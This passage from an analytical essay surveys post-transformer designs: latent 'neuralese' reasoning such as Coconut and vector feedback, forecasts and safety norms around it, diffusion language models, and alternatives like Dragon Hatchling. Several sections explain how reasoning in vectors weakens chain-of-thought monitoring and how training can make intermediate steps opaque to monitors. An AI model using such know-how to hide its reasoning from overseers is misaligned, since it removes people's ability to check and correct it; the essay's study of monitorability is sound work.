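$$\log_2 100{,}352\approx 16.6 \text{ bits}$$

The vector behind the token had 1,536 entries. At 16 bits per entry, that is 24,576 bits, almost 1,500 times as much as the token can carry. A larger vocabulary would hardly help, since a token chosen from a million can carry at most about 20 bits.

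This comparison exaggerates the loss, because much of the vector is probably redundant and later tokens can still attend to the KV cache. The tighter restriction, which underlies Korbak and colleagues' argument, is that results from late blocks reach early blocks only through written tokens. Wang and colleagues add that the last block's output doesn't enter the cache, so the model has to put a finished result into words or compute it again.

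*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a review from the research group Aether, gives two more reasons to doubt the bandwidth argument. Tokens may already preserve the distinctions that matter, and a narrow channel may leave the early layers free to specialise in things like syntax. Even so, according to the review, it would be strange if words turned out to be the best medium for a machine that can use vectors.

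### Coconut

The best-known attempt is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, developed at Meta. After reading a question, the model switches into a latent mode in which its final vector for one position becomes the input for the next:

$$x_t=h_{t-1}\quad\text{instead of}\quad x_t=e(\text{token}_t)$$

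Here $e$ looks up a token's embedding. After a set number of these vectors, the model returns to writing text.

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on problems with written solutions. They began with the full solutions, then replaced the first reasoning step with one or two vectors, then the first two steps, and so on until no written steps were left. They scored the model only on the remaining text, so the vectors could hold whatever helped predict it.

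They tested the result on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require finding a path through a web of invented categories. Two of the comparison models went through the same gradual removal of written steps but never received vectors.

| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Steps removed, blank "pause" tokens in their place | 24.1% | 96.6% |
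| Steps removed, nothing in their place | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| No reasoning at any stage | 16.5% | 76.7% |

On ProsQA, a model with nothing in place of the removed steps did nearly as well as Coconut, so most of the gain people usually cite as Coconut's success came from the training schedule. GSM8K is the better test of the vectors themselves. Coconut scored ten percentage points above the pause tokens there and almost nine below written reasoning. It used about 8 tokens per problem, compared with 25 for written reasoning. When Hao and colleagues skipped the gradual schedule and trained on the vectors from the start, the GSM8K score fell to 14.4%, below that of the model with no reasoning.

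Hao and colleagues examined what the vectors contained by making the model continue in words after each one and recording how likely it was to name each category. In one puzzle, the most likely category after the first vector, at 33%, was on a wrong branch. After the second, the model gave 87% to a category on a different branch. It had evidently kept several options open, whereas a written step would have committed it to one. Hao told Quanta Magazine (2025) that this ability to hold uncertainty makes latent reasoning a fundamentally different pattern, and suspected that Coconut would do better if it learned to reason this way from the start instead of being adapted from a finished model.

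Later work has mostly used small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines Coconut and a successor, CODI, which learns to match the internal states of a teacher that reasons in text. The largest model in that study has 4 billion parameters.

### Feeding back the vector along with the token

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, keep the written token and send the vector back with it. The next input is

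$$x_t=W^H h_{t-1}\odot\sigma(W^G e_t)$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding of the token just written, $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned matrices, $\sigma$ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The token therefore controls how much of each entry of the transformed vector gets through. This adds less than 1% to the work of generating a token.

Such a model still writes text one token at a time, so it looks ordinary from outside, and it takes no more steps in total than a standard model of the same size. But the long chain of steps no longer has to pass through the tokens. By Redwood Research's depth formula, one pass through the 24-block test model takes about 1,800 serial steps. At the tenth token, the unwritten chain therefore passes 17,000 steps, the ceiling for open models that reason in text. Redwood applies the same count to models that write tokens alongside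 the vectors, because they also have the unreadable path.

Wang and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, they scored as follows (the programming scores allow three attempts):

| Test | Standard, 400 billion tokens | With feedback, 400 billion tokens | Standard, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 68.4 | 70.7 | 70.1 |
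| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 46.4 | 49.0 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval, programming | 44.9 | 46.4 | 50.0 |
| MBPP, programming | 40.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 |

The feedback model scored one to three points higher than the standard model, but training it took about 1.5 times as much computation. It used about 60% as much computation as the trillion-token model in the last column, and did better at mathematics but worse at programming. The two runs also used different batch sizes, so comparing them doesn't exactly isolate the effect of feedback.

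The gain is useful but modest for a channel over a thousand times wider, which suggests that text loses less information than the raw bit count implies. Wang and colleagues expect larger models to benefit more because their final vectors contain more processed information, but they have not tested this.

Before fine-tuning, the model often wrote shorter solutions when it used the feedback, as one would expect if some of the reasoning had moved into the vectors. The effect weakened after fine-tuning on ordinary written solutions, perhaps because those examples taught the model to spell everything out again. This is only mildly reassuring for anyone who monitors the text, because the model still wrote out its reasoning but had less need to. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes chain-of-thought monitoring harder and suggest building monitors that read the vectors directly.

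### Training without going one token at a time

The main obstacle to latent reasoning has been that it is slow to train. When a standard transformer trains on an existing text, every input is available from the start, so it can process all the positions at once. If the final vector from each position is fed into the next, the input at position 500 depends on the vector from position 499, which depends on the one from 498, and so on. Exact training on a text of 8,192 tokens would therefore take 8,192 runs of the stack, one after another. Kimi K3's recurrent layers avoid this problem because their updates are linear in the memory, but the same method doesn't work for a whole stack of attention and feed-forward layers, which is not linear.

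With $n$ vectors, Coconut needed $n+1$ successive passes, which is tolerable when $n$ is six but not when it is several thousand.

Wang and colleagues use an approximation. After an ordinary first pass, the program shifts each final vector one position to the right, combines it with the token there, and runs the stack again on all positions at once. A third pass does the same with the second pass's vectors. After $k$ passes, a vector has influenced tokens up to $k-1$ places later, and the model has to generalise from that range to answers hundreds or thousands of tokens long.

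A model trained on a mixture of one and two passes became unstable when the feedback ran for longer than in training. When 3% of the training batches had three passes, the loss stayed flat through 30 rounds of feedback, and the model was similarly stable after 1,000. Wang and colleagues don't know why three passes are enough, and some training schedules that used less compute failed.

The extra computation needed for training once looked prohibitive, but the first 75% of training can be ordinary, so the complete run takes only 28% to 50% more computation than usual, at least for a model with 1 billion parameters. Several other groups published related methods in 2026. The Latent Recurrent Transformer and T²MLR, for example, send a vector from a late middle layer back to an early middle one. Wang and colleagues see no reason to expect any one version to win.

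Another drawback is that these models can't speed up generation by predicting several tokens per step, as standard models can, because each step needs the previous step's vector. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes, suits them in one respect, because the model has to write its attempts token by token anyway. But some methods also require calculating how likely the current model would be to produce a text that an earlier version wrote, which is difficult because the text doesn't record the vectors. Wang and colleagues show that a few passes approximate this likelihood well, but they have not tested the approach in reinforcement learning.

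A company could train an ordinary transformer for most of a run and decide near the end whether to add feedback, so outsiders might have little warning of a change.

### Forecasts of neuralese

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, forecast that by April 2027 research would have reduced the efficiency loss from neuralese and increased its benefits. It allowed for other routes to a similar result, such as models that think in an artificial language or companies that train the written reasoning to look nice. The work by Wang and colleagues is a fair match for the predicted reduction in efficiency loss, but the public evidence for increased benefits is a gain of a few points in a small model. April 2027 is four months away, which looks too soon for a leading public model to reason in vectors, although a company could be further along in private.

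Fabien Roger asked a broader question in *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*. By early transformative AI, Roger means the first publicly announced system that speeds up AI progress 30-fold, so that companies do 300 days' work in ten days. Such a system "primarily uses text" if it performs at least a million serial operations to reach an answer and every chain of more than 100,000 of them passes through readable text. Roger counts only heavy operations such as matrix multiplications, with four per transformer block, or about 400 for one pass through GPT-3.

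The threshold of 100,000 operations is high enough that a model the size of GPT-3 could reason in vectors for 250 steps, write a word, and still count as using text. The 24-block model of Wang and colleagues would reach it only after about 1,040 tokens, and Coconut, which uses only a handful of vectors, would stay far below it. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* also objects that the threshold is too high. It estimates that current models perform at most about 500 operations between tokens, says that 100,000 would already be a strong departure, and uses 10,000 instead. The choice of threshold affects whether a model that reasons in vectors only in short bursts counts as using text, but a model that fed its vectors back throughout a long answer would exceed either one.

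On Manifold's *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?*, the probability that text would remain primary fell from 56% in May 2025 to 47% that December. On Manifold's *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?*, where SOTA means one of the top three to five models, the probabilities in December 2025 were 38% by January 2027, 54% by January 2028 and 87% by January 2030. This second market's definition of neuralese includes designs that feed back a vector along with a token, but excludes models that loop a fixed number of times. Read literally, it might include Kimi K3, whose memories pass through the same layers at every token without becoming text, though its author presumably didn't intend that.

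The forecast on a third question, Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"*, moved the other way. The probability of this happening in a widely used model by the end of 2030 fell from 86% in November 2025 to 70% in February 2026. The question's criteria are also looser, since it would probably resolve yes if written reasoning merely became unintelligible.

These prices are weak evidence because each market had between seven and 22 traders using play money, and the prices predate both the work by Wang and colleagues and the dispute over GPT-6 Astra. The 38% for January 2027 now looks much too high, since less than a month remains and no such model has been announced. The prices for later dates are harder to fault, because the training obstacle has become smaller since they were set.

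### Will safety norms slow the change?

Developers have a reason to avoid latent reasoning even if it works, because they would lose a way to monitor their models. In a 2025 position paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, suggest that companies consider whether to go ahead with an architecture whose reasoning they can't monitor. If a company releases such a model, they suggest it record the decision in the system card. This is much weaker than a promise not to build such a model. They also caution against firm commitments, because directly training a model's reasoning might turn out to be safer than leaving it alone.

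The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) goes a little further. The Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, advises preferring architectures that need written reasoning for long serial thought, "all else equal", until interpretability methods offer similar insight. That condition removes much of the advice's force, since a company would switch only if it expected the new architecture to perform better. OpenAI has a more concrete stake in written reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues call monitorability a "core pillar" of the company's safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and say that the company has so far relied partly on written reasoning to achieve it.

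Redwood Research's 2026 proposal asks AI companies for disclosure instead of restraint. Companies would report regularly, with outside verification, how far their architectures allow latent reasoning or latent communication between copies of a model. The proposal suggests opaque serial depth as the measure because a company can report it without revealing the whole design. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, an ICML 2026 paper, proposes four indicators of how natural and faithful the written reasoning is and how much it helps a monitor. In its audit, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four.

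Competition could erode these norms. *13 Arguments* considers it unlikely that companies would keep readable reasoning for long if neuralese models were much more capable. A commenter on the review points out that even Anthropic decided to build frontier models, and expects every company to adopt neuralese once it brings a real gain and the immediate problems with behaviour are fixed. According to *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026), Microsoft's safety report warns about neuralese and quotes a draft code of conduct: "if humans can't understand it, humans can't oversee it". Yet Microsoft researchers helped to develop the full-bandwidth transformer. That is a small research model, which is very different from a product, but the concern evidently didn't stop the research. The norms also don't cover everyone, as the 2025 paper had no authors from Chinese companies.

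However, readable reasoning is useful to the companies themselves. Engineers use it to learn why a model ignored an instruction, and OpenAI trains models on written reasoning about its safety rules. Another commenter on *13 Arguments* suggests that it could also make models more capable, because a model can find the mistake in a written solution, correct it and train on the corrected version. Abandoning readable reasoning would also damage a company's reputation. When the report about Astra's architecture appeared, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that if true it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). OpenAI's chief scientist then publicly gave a figure for the depth of its models. The report described only a modest amount of looping, so full feedback would provoke a much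 stronger reaction.

The norms against reasoning in vectors will probably hold while the benefit is a few points on a benchmark, because companies also have practical reasons to stay with text. They would be much less likely to hold if the gain matched that from using several times as much computation in training. For gains between these, disclosure could help. A company might switch only because it suspects that its rivals already have, and verified figures would let it check. DeepSeek and Moonshot already provide most of this information by publishing their weights, so secrecy is mainly a problem with the leading American companies.

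### A loss of text before a loss of activations

The model by Wang and colleagues is still a transformer on the strict reading, because feedback changes only the input to the stack. So the change that would most damage chain-of-thought monitoring might not count as leaving the transformer.

Reasoning in vectors would do less damage to tools that read activations, since the model keeps its blocks and its residual stream. Hao and colleagues applied the output layer to Coconut's first vector in a mathematics problem, much as the logit lens does, and the most likely tokens often matched intermediate results of the calculation. In tests on artificial sequences, Wang and colleagues found that feedback let probes recover information from early layers that those layers normally lack. Researchers would have to retrain their probes, but they would still have activations to train them on.

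It is less certain whether the vectors would stay readable after much more training. A model learns the meanings of its tokens from human text, and in ordinary training no gradient passes back through the choice of a token to reshape those meanings. Wang and colleagues do let gradients flow back through the vectors, so training can turn them into whatever code is most useful for the next step. Redwood Research considers this an especially likely way for a model's intermediate steps to become hard to monitor. Training can shape the activations in any transformer in the same way, but when the model reasons in text, a monitor that can't interpret the activations can still read the text.

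## Language models that generate text by diffusion

All the models described so far generate text from left to right and cannot go back to change a token. A diffusion language model starts with a stretch of blanks or random tokens and improves all of it over several passes. The idea comes from image generators, which begin with random static and gradually remove the noise. The network that removes the noise is usually a transformer, so diffusion mostly changes how a model generates text and leaves the transformer blocks unchanged.

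### Filling in a short sentence

In masked diffusion, a common form of the method, "noise" means hidden tokens. Suppose someone asks where Maria saw the dogs, and the program reserves six positions for the answer, one per word. It might fill them in three passes, with confidence figures like these invented ones:

| Pass | Text at the start | Predictions for the blanks | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | _ _ _ _ _ _ | She 97%, saw 80%, them 60%, at 40%, the 90%, park 45% | She, the |
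| 2 | She _ _ _ the _ | saw 95%, them 92%, in 55%, park 60% | saw, them |
| 3 | She saw them _ the _ | in 80%, park 85% | in, park |

On every pass, the network predicts all the hidden tokens. The program keeps the most confident predictions and hides the rest again. The network first predicted "at" for the fourth word, but its prediction had changed to "in" by the time the program kept one for that position. An ordinary model would have needed six passes to write the same sentence.

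The method's weakness shows in the last pass, where the network predicts both missing words before the program fills in either. If "in the park" and "on the beach" are equally likely, the network gives each preposition 50% and each noun 50%. A program that draws the two words independently will write "in the beach" or "on the park" half the time. A left-to-right model generates the preposition first and then a noun to match.

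### How training differs

An ordinary language model learns to minimise

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p\left(x^i\mid x^1,\dots,x^{i-1}\right)$$

where $x^i$ is the $i$-th of $L$ tokens. For masked diffusion, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, pick a random number $t$ between 0 and 1, hide each token with probability $t$, and minimise the average of

$$-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{hidden}}\log p\left(x^i\mid \text{visible tokens}\right)$$

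Dividing by $t$ keeps lightly masked texts from counting less just because they have fewer masked tokens. The network must learn to fill in any set of masked tokens from any surrounding text, a broader task than continuing a text from the left. Each text also provides less training signal, because only the masked tokens, on average half the text, contribute to the loss.

Nie and colleagues change the transformer's structure only by removing the mask that hides later tokens, so attention runs in both directions. They minimise an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, whereas ordinary training minimises the negative log-likelihood itself. Earlier work had estimated that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much computation as ordinary training to reach the same likelihood. Nie and colleagues argue that likelihood is an indirect measure of usefulness and that comparing a bound with an exact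 value is unfair. On six benchmark tasks, their models did about as well as ordinary ones they trained on the same data.

### From LLaDA to Mercury 3

Their main model, LLaDA, appeared in February 2025 with 8 billion parameters. It scored 65.9 on MMLU and 49.8 on BBH, while Meta's Llama 3 of the same size scored 65.4 and 57.6. That was a strong result for a model trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3. But Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, scored 74.2 and 70.4. LLaDA beat GPT-4o at recalling the preceding line of a poem, an unusual task that is hard for models that learn only to continue text.

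In the same month, the start-up Inception launched Mercury. In *The Next Step for dLLMs*, Inception's chief executive, Ermon, calls it the first diffusion language model on the market. Google previewed Gemini Diffusion that May. In *DiffusionGemma*, Willison (2026) recalls measuring its speed at 857 tokens per second, while *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, an essay on what might follow the transformer, gives 1,479. Neither company disclosed the size of its model, and Google made no further announcement about Gemini Diffusion.

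Ant Group and several Chinese universities built the largest diffusion model of known size by converting an ordinary model with 100 billion parameters (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025, *LLaDA2.0*). The converted model averaged 73.2 across 47 benchmarks, compared with 72.2 for Ling-flash-2.0, an ordinary model from the same family, and 73.6 for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. Conversion therefore seems to have done little harm to average performance, though Ling-flash-2.0 scored higher on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, by 67.1 to 62.0.

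Google's research led to DiffusionGemma, an open-weight model released on June 10, 2026, with 25.2 billion parameters, 3.8 billion of them active for each token. Google converted it from an ordinary Gemma 4 model. DiffusionGemma generates about 1,500 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100, about five times as fast as that Gemma 4 model with a standard method for speeding up generation.

Inception's Mercury 3, released on October 19, 2026, is probably the largest diffusion language model now in service. In *Introducing Mercury 2.5*, Inception had described Mercury 3's predecessor as, to the company's knowledge, the largest diffusion language model ever trained. According to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, Mercury 3 has more than 40 times as many parameters as Mercury 1, generates 1,068 tokens per second, and matches or outperforms OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

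Luna and Haiku are their companies' small, fast models, so Mercury 3 is at least one tier behind the frontier. Ermon makes the same comparison, and *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics* (Hiner, 2026) places the model level with low- and mid-tier ones. One of Inception's customers found that Mercury 3 completed half of 50 web-navigation tasks, significantly more than GPT-6.1 Sol, but that is a narrow test.

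The previous version was further behind. In *Mercury 2.5*, Artificial Analysis ranked it 91st of 175 on its index of general ability, with 12 points against a median of 13 for models of similar price. It ranked second for speed, at 770 tokens per second, although Inception advertised 1,107.

### What DiffusionGemma gives up for speed

Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) has the most useful comparison of generating text by diffusion and generating it one token at a time, because DiffusionGemma can do both. Its finished weights still fit the original Gemma 4 architecture.

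| Test | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | Gemma 4 | Mercury 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, competition mathematics | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 91.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 75.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 79.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, a broad exam | 77.6 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 77.6 |
| Tau2 Retail, customer service | 71.5 | 75.4 | 85.5 | not tested |
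| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 | 600 |

DiffusionGemma scores 19 points below Gemma 4 on AIME, but it recovers 15 of them when the same weights write from left to right. In programming, it recovers only about two of eight points. So some of the loss comes from parallel generation and some from the retraining. Answer length matters too, since longer reasoning usually helps. DiffusionGemma averaged about 4,000 tokens per answer by diffusion and 5,200 from left to right, while Gemma 4 averaged 7,200.

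The report attributes the gap partly to the short conversion, which used less than 10% as many training tokens as Gemma 4 itself. A company might close some of the gap by training a diffusion model from the start with a frontier budget, but nobody has published such an attempt.

Besides its speed, DiffusionGemma has the advantage that it can revise any token in the stretch it is working on, including those it accepted on an earlier pass. It replaces hidden tokens with random ones from the vocabulary. In one test, the prompt asked for the value of $7\times(\sqrt{111+10}-3)-9^2$, with the answer first and the reasoning second. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the steps and then corrected itself to −25. DiffusionGemma also began with −1, but changed it to −15 and then −25 as it developed the reasoning, and after five passes its answer and reasoning agreed. A reasoning model could avoid the problem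 by thinking first, so the advantage is greatest when there is no time for that or when earlier and later parts of the text constrain each other. After light fine-tuning, DiffusionGemma's accuracy on sudoku rose from zero to 84%.

### Which obstacles became smaller in 2026

The original LLaDA could not use a KV cache. In an ordinary model, the keys and values of earlier tokens never depend on later ones, so they stay valid as the text grows. LLaDA's attention runs in both directions, so changing one token can alter the keys and values of all the others. Each pass therefore has to process the full text again, as *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) explains.

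Block diffusion largely solves this. The model fills one block of text by diffusion, freezes it, stores its keys and values, and moves on to the next. Bie and colleagues point out that an ordinary language model is the special case with blocks of one token. They converted one to block diffusion by raising the block length in stages from 1 to 4,096 tokens and then reducing it to 32. DiffusionGemma uses blocks of 256 tokens. However, a block diffusion model can't revise a finished block, so it can correct only the last paragraph or so of its text.

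Reinforcement learning has also become easier. The difficulty, as with models that feed their vectors back, is calculating how likely the model was to write a given answer. An ordinary model multiplies its token probabilities, but a diffusion model can reach the same answer by filling the blanks in a huge number of different orders, too many to add up their probabilities. When Bie and colleagues tuned their model on human preferences, they used the bound from the training loss instead of the exact likelihood. For DiffusionGemma, Google combined reinforcement learning with training the model to finish in fewer passes. This raised the average score on science and programming questions by ten points and increased the number of tokens generated per pass from 5 to nearly 20.

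That stage also reduced the damage from fixing many tokens at once. DiffusionGemma accepts tokens from most to least certain until their combined uncertainty reaches a set limit, and it stops when its predictions are highly certain and no longer changing. It takes at most 48 passes over a block and averages about 12. Rigid formats need as few as two or three, while ordinary prose needs more. Before the reinforcement learning, the model often fell into repetitive loops when limited to 48 passes. It still occasionally gets stuck repeating a word such as "the". The scores above show that the quality problem has shrunk but remains.

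The cost of serving many users has changed least. A processor that generates text for one person spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, which leaves its arithmetic units partly idle. Diffusion uses this idle capacity. A pass over 256 positions takes about three times as long as an ordinary pass over one, but yields around 20 tokens. However, with 12 passes per block and one more to fill the cache, a diffusion model processes every position 13 times, while an ordinary model processes it once. In a busy data centre, one fetch of the weights serves many users, so the arithmetic units have no idle capacity and the extra arithmetic costs money.

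In Google's test, the ordinary Gemma 4 produced more text in total than the diffusion model once there were about 32 simultaneous requests. Google had not tuned the software for large batches, so that threshold could change. In the launch announcement, *DiffusionGemma*, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) nevertheless warn of higher costs in heavily used cloud services and recommend the standard Gemma 4 for the best quality.

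Mercury's prices suggest that the penalty is bearable. Inception lists Mercury 3 at 20 cents per million input tokens and 70 cents per million output tokens, slightly more than the off-peak rates for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. But the start-up may be selling below cost to win customers, and it halved those prices at launch.

### Frontier, niche or decoding method

Diffusion models already do well in products where users notice delays. OpenCall, which builds telephone agents, gets a median response time of about 170 milliseconds with Mercury. The programming company Augment Code uses Mercury to condense long sessions, which cut the wait from about 150 seconds to 27. In such coding agents, a diffusion model can handle quick supporting tasks while another model plans and writes the code.

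Diffusion looks much less likely to take over the frontier in the next few years. It does worst when quality is the priority and when a model serves enormous numbers of users at once, and both conditions apply to the leading companies. These companies would also have to redo much of their reinforcement learning, and the best-documented conversion of an existing model to diffusion made it worse on almost every test.

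There are two decent arguments for diffusion. One is that a faster model can write more reasoning in the same time, which could make up for weaker individual steps, though Google's training made DiffusionGemma terser. The other is that diffusion models may learn more from limited data. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) cites experiments in which they overtook ordinary models when both were trained repeatedly on the same limited text. That makes sense, because moving the blanks creates a new exercise from the same text. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also finds that training with random tokens instead of blanks needs more parameters but less data for the same computation. Diffusion would become more attractive if companies ran out of good text before they ran out of processors, but the largest model in that study had 10 billion parameters.

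Researchers are also reviving methods that add noise to vectors instead of swapping tokens, as Dieleman (2026) describes in *Continuous diffusion language models*. Such a model would refine vectors over many passes and turn them into words at the end, which would bring it close to latent reasoning. Even DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth at first looks 28.6 times as high as Gemma 4's, according to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026).

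Diffusion is most likely to enter frontier models as a decoding method. Many companies already speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small drafting model proposes perhaps eight tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This typically yields three to six tokens per pass, and with the right acceptance rule the text has the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. An ordinary drafter writes its proposal one token at a time, while a diffusion drafter such as DFlash, from 2026, proposes a whole block at once. Nvidia's Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion uses one set of weights for both drafting and checking. With a separate drafter, a company gets part of diffusion's speed gain without retraining its main model, which remains a transformer on the strict reading and still predicts a single next token that researchers can study.

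## Proposed replacements and what they must overcome

Diffusion, looping and recurrent layers mostly reuse the transformer's blocks. A smaller group of researchers wants a different design, and on May 5, 2026, four people debated in San Francisco whether to replace the transformer. Łukasz Kaiser, one of its eight inventors, defended it. Llion Jones, another of the eight and now chief technology officer of Sakana AI, argued for replacing it, as did Adrian Kosowski, chief scientist of the start-up Pathway. Mathias Lechner, chief technology officer of the start-up Liquid AI, argued for using both transformers and other designs.

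Pathway, which sells one of the alternatives, hosted the event, and its chief executive was one of the two moderators. Its announcement, *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers* (2026), promised a "clapometer" to pick the winner, but applause at such an event proves little. The summary of The Neuron's *What the Transformer vs. Post-Transformer debate revealed about AI's next architecture* (2026) emphasizes the tests that will decide the matter rather than a winner.

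### The case against the transformer

Jones said in 2025 that he was sick of transformers and that the influx of money and talent had narrowed research when it should have broadened it. Researchers have tried many alternatives, and most failed. But the ones that Narang's group rebuilt at Google were changes to the transformer, so their results are little evidence about designs not based on it. Sakana's own attempt, the Continuous Thought Machine, gives each artificial neuron a short memory of its past activity. Its 2025 paper covers images, mazes and small puzzles, but not language modelling.

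"The Topological Trouble With Transformers", a Google DeepMind paper described by the Chinese technology site Huxiu in *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026), raises a more technical complaint about memory. A transformer can look back at everything in its context, but it has no internal state that it keeps up to date. In a number-guessing game, for example, it may give contradictory feedback, presumably because it never settled on a number. A model can get around this by writing the number down in its chain of thought. Recurrent layers like those in Kimi K3 also help because they maintain such a state.

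Kosowski's main argument, made with colleagues at Pathway, is that transformers do not reliably extend their reasoning to problems longer than those they trained on, so short tests are a poor guide to how a model will behave when it runs alone for a long time. They want an architecture whose behaviour becomes predictable as it grows, much as a gas has a temperature although nobody tracks its molecules. However, they also note that people now give models tasks equivalent to weeks of human work, up from hours. Transformers account for most of that progress.

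### Dragon Hatchling

Pathway's design is the most complete of the proposed replacements. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, start from a network of neurons in which a connection gets stronger when activity in one neuron leads to activity in another. The version they trained, BDH-GPU, expresses the same idea in matrices. A model with 25 million parameters has 32,768 neurons, and each token has a vector $x$ with one entry per neuron. Every layer then does the following:

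1. It adds some activity to $x$. The added amounts are never negative, so unlike in a transformer's residual stream, a later layer can't cancel what an earlier one wrote.
2. It uses $x$ to look something up in a memory matrix $\rho$.
3. It turns the result into a second set of neuron activities, which can be above zero only for neurons that are already active in $x$.
4. It compresses those activities into a vector $v$ of 256 numbers and passes that to the next layer.

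The memory works as follows, where $v$ is the vector that came from the layer below:

$$a_t=\rho_{t-1}x_t,\qquad \rho_t=(\rho_{t-1}+v_t x_t^{\top})\,U$$

This is linear attention, with $x$ serving as both query and key and $U$ rotating or fading older entries. Its keys are unusually long, with 32,768 entries compared with 128 in Kimi K3. Only about 5% of a key's entries are above zero, so two unrelated tokens mostly activate different neurons and interfere much less.

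Dragon Hatchling's layers all share the same three matrices. The Universal Transformer, which Kaiser helped to invent, also shares weights across layers. But Dragon Hatchling has no softmax attention, so it is not transformer-like in either sense.

The large keys need a lot of memory. Each layer of the 25-million-parameter model stores 32,768 × 256 numbers, or about 8.4 million. Its ten layers store 84 million, more than three times the number of parameters. The recurrent layers of Kimi K3, a model over 100,000 times larger, store about 109 million. Because BDH-GPU grows almost entirely by adding neurons, its memory grows in proportion to its parameters. At the same ratio, a version with 100 billion parameters would need about 670 GB for every long conversation, at two bytes per number. Sharing one memory between layers would reduce this, but the basic version doesn't do so.

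Kosowski and colleagues compared BDH models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters with GPT-2-style transformers of the same size, trained on the same data. BDH did about as well on language and translation. In the translation test, the version that matched the transformer at every size had extra gates beyond the basic design.

That is a respectable result for such a different design, but the comparison is unfair because the two models use different amounts of computation. A transformer uses each weight about once per token, while BDH-GPU reuses its matrices in every layer. With ten layers, it would do roughly ten times the arithmetic of a transformer with the same number of parameters, unless the software could skip the inactive neurons, which the simple implementation does not do. GPT-2 is also an old baseline, from 2019. The most promising claim may be that BDH learns more from each token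 of data, which would matter to a company that was running out of training text.

Pathway's next model is a better test of Kosowski's argument about long tasks. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-million-parameter system trained on ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The system stores the examples in its recurrent memory and then reasons in vectors rather than text. It solved 29.5% of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, with two attempts at each, for an estimated $0.0007 per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on its low setting, solved 34.2% and cost about 11 times as much per task at its reduced price.

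We can infer little about BDH-CQ's architecture from its cost. Luna is a general model that can also write essays and programs, while BDH-CQ was trained on ARC-style puzzles and does nothing else. Engdahl and colleagues calculated BDH-CQ's cost from hardware time, whereas some of the other systems' costs are retail prices. They also did not compare BDH-CQ with a transformer of the same size trained on the same puzzles, and they keep its update rules and dimensions secret.

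Their experiments on longer puzzles are more revealing. After examples with two to four bars to sort by height, the model was nearly perfect up to five bars. It then got 29 of 36 outputs right with six bars, 8 of 24 with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. In a second test with eight bars, adding one example of that length raised the score from 0 to 13 out of 24. Other rules carried over to longer puzzles. After seeing examples of one to three cells, the model extended a line up to eight cells without error. But the theory was meant to make generalisation such as sorting eight bars after practising on four reliable. Such a small model is limited evidence, but so far there is no sign that BDH has escaped the problem Kosowski sees in transformers.

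### Liquid AI's hybrids

Lechner's position matches what Liquid AI makes. Its LFM2 models, from 2025, are for phones and laptops, where memory is scarce. Of the 16 layers in the 1.2-billion-parameter version, six use softmax attention and ten use short convolutions, which mix each token with the two before it and need almost no cache. LFM2 is therefore a hybrid, and counts as transformer-like on the broad reading.

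Liquid AI reported that this model performed about as well as Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, which is almost 50% larger, and ran up to twice as fast on ordinary processors. The two companies used different data and training, so the comparison doesn't show how much the design contributed. In an earlier matched test with about 1 billion parameters, a design from Liquid AI's automated search performed about as well as a transformer while using a cache up to 90% smaller. The company also released a 40-billion-parameter model in 2024 but did not publish its architecture.

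Combining softmax attention with convolutions is the safest position in the debate, and most of the evidence from 2026 favours it. But people who take this position give up the claim that the transformer needs replacing, because they keep the softmax layers for exact recall, which convolutions can't do.

### Joint-embedding models

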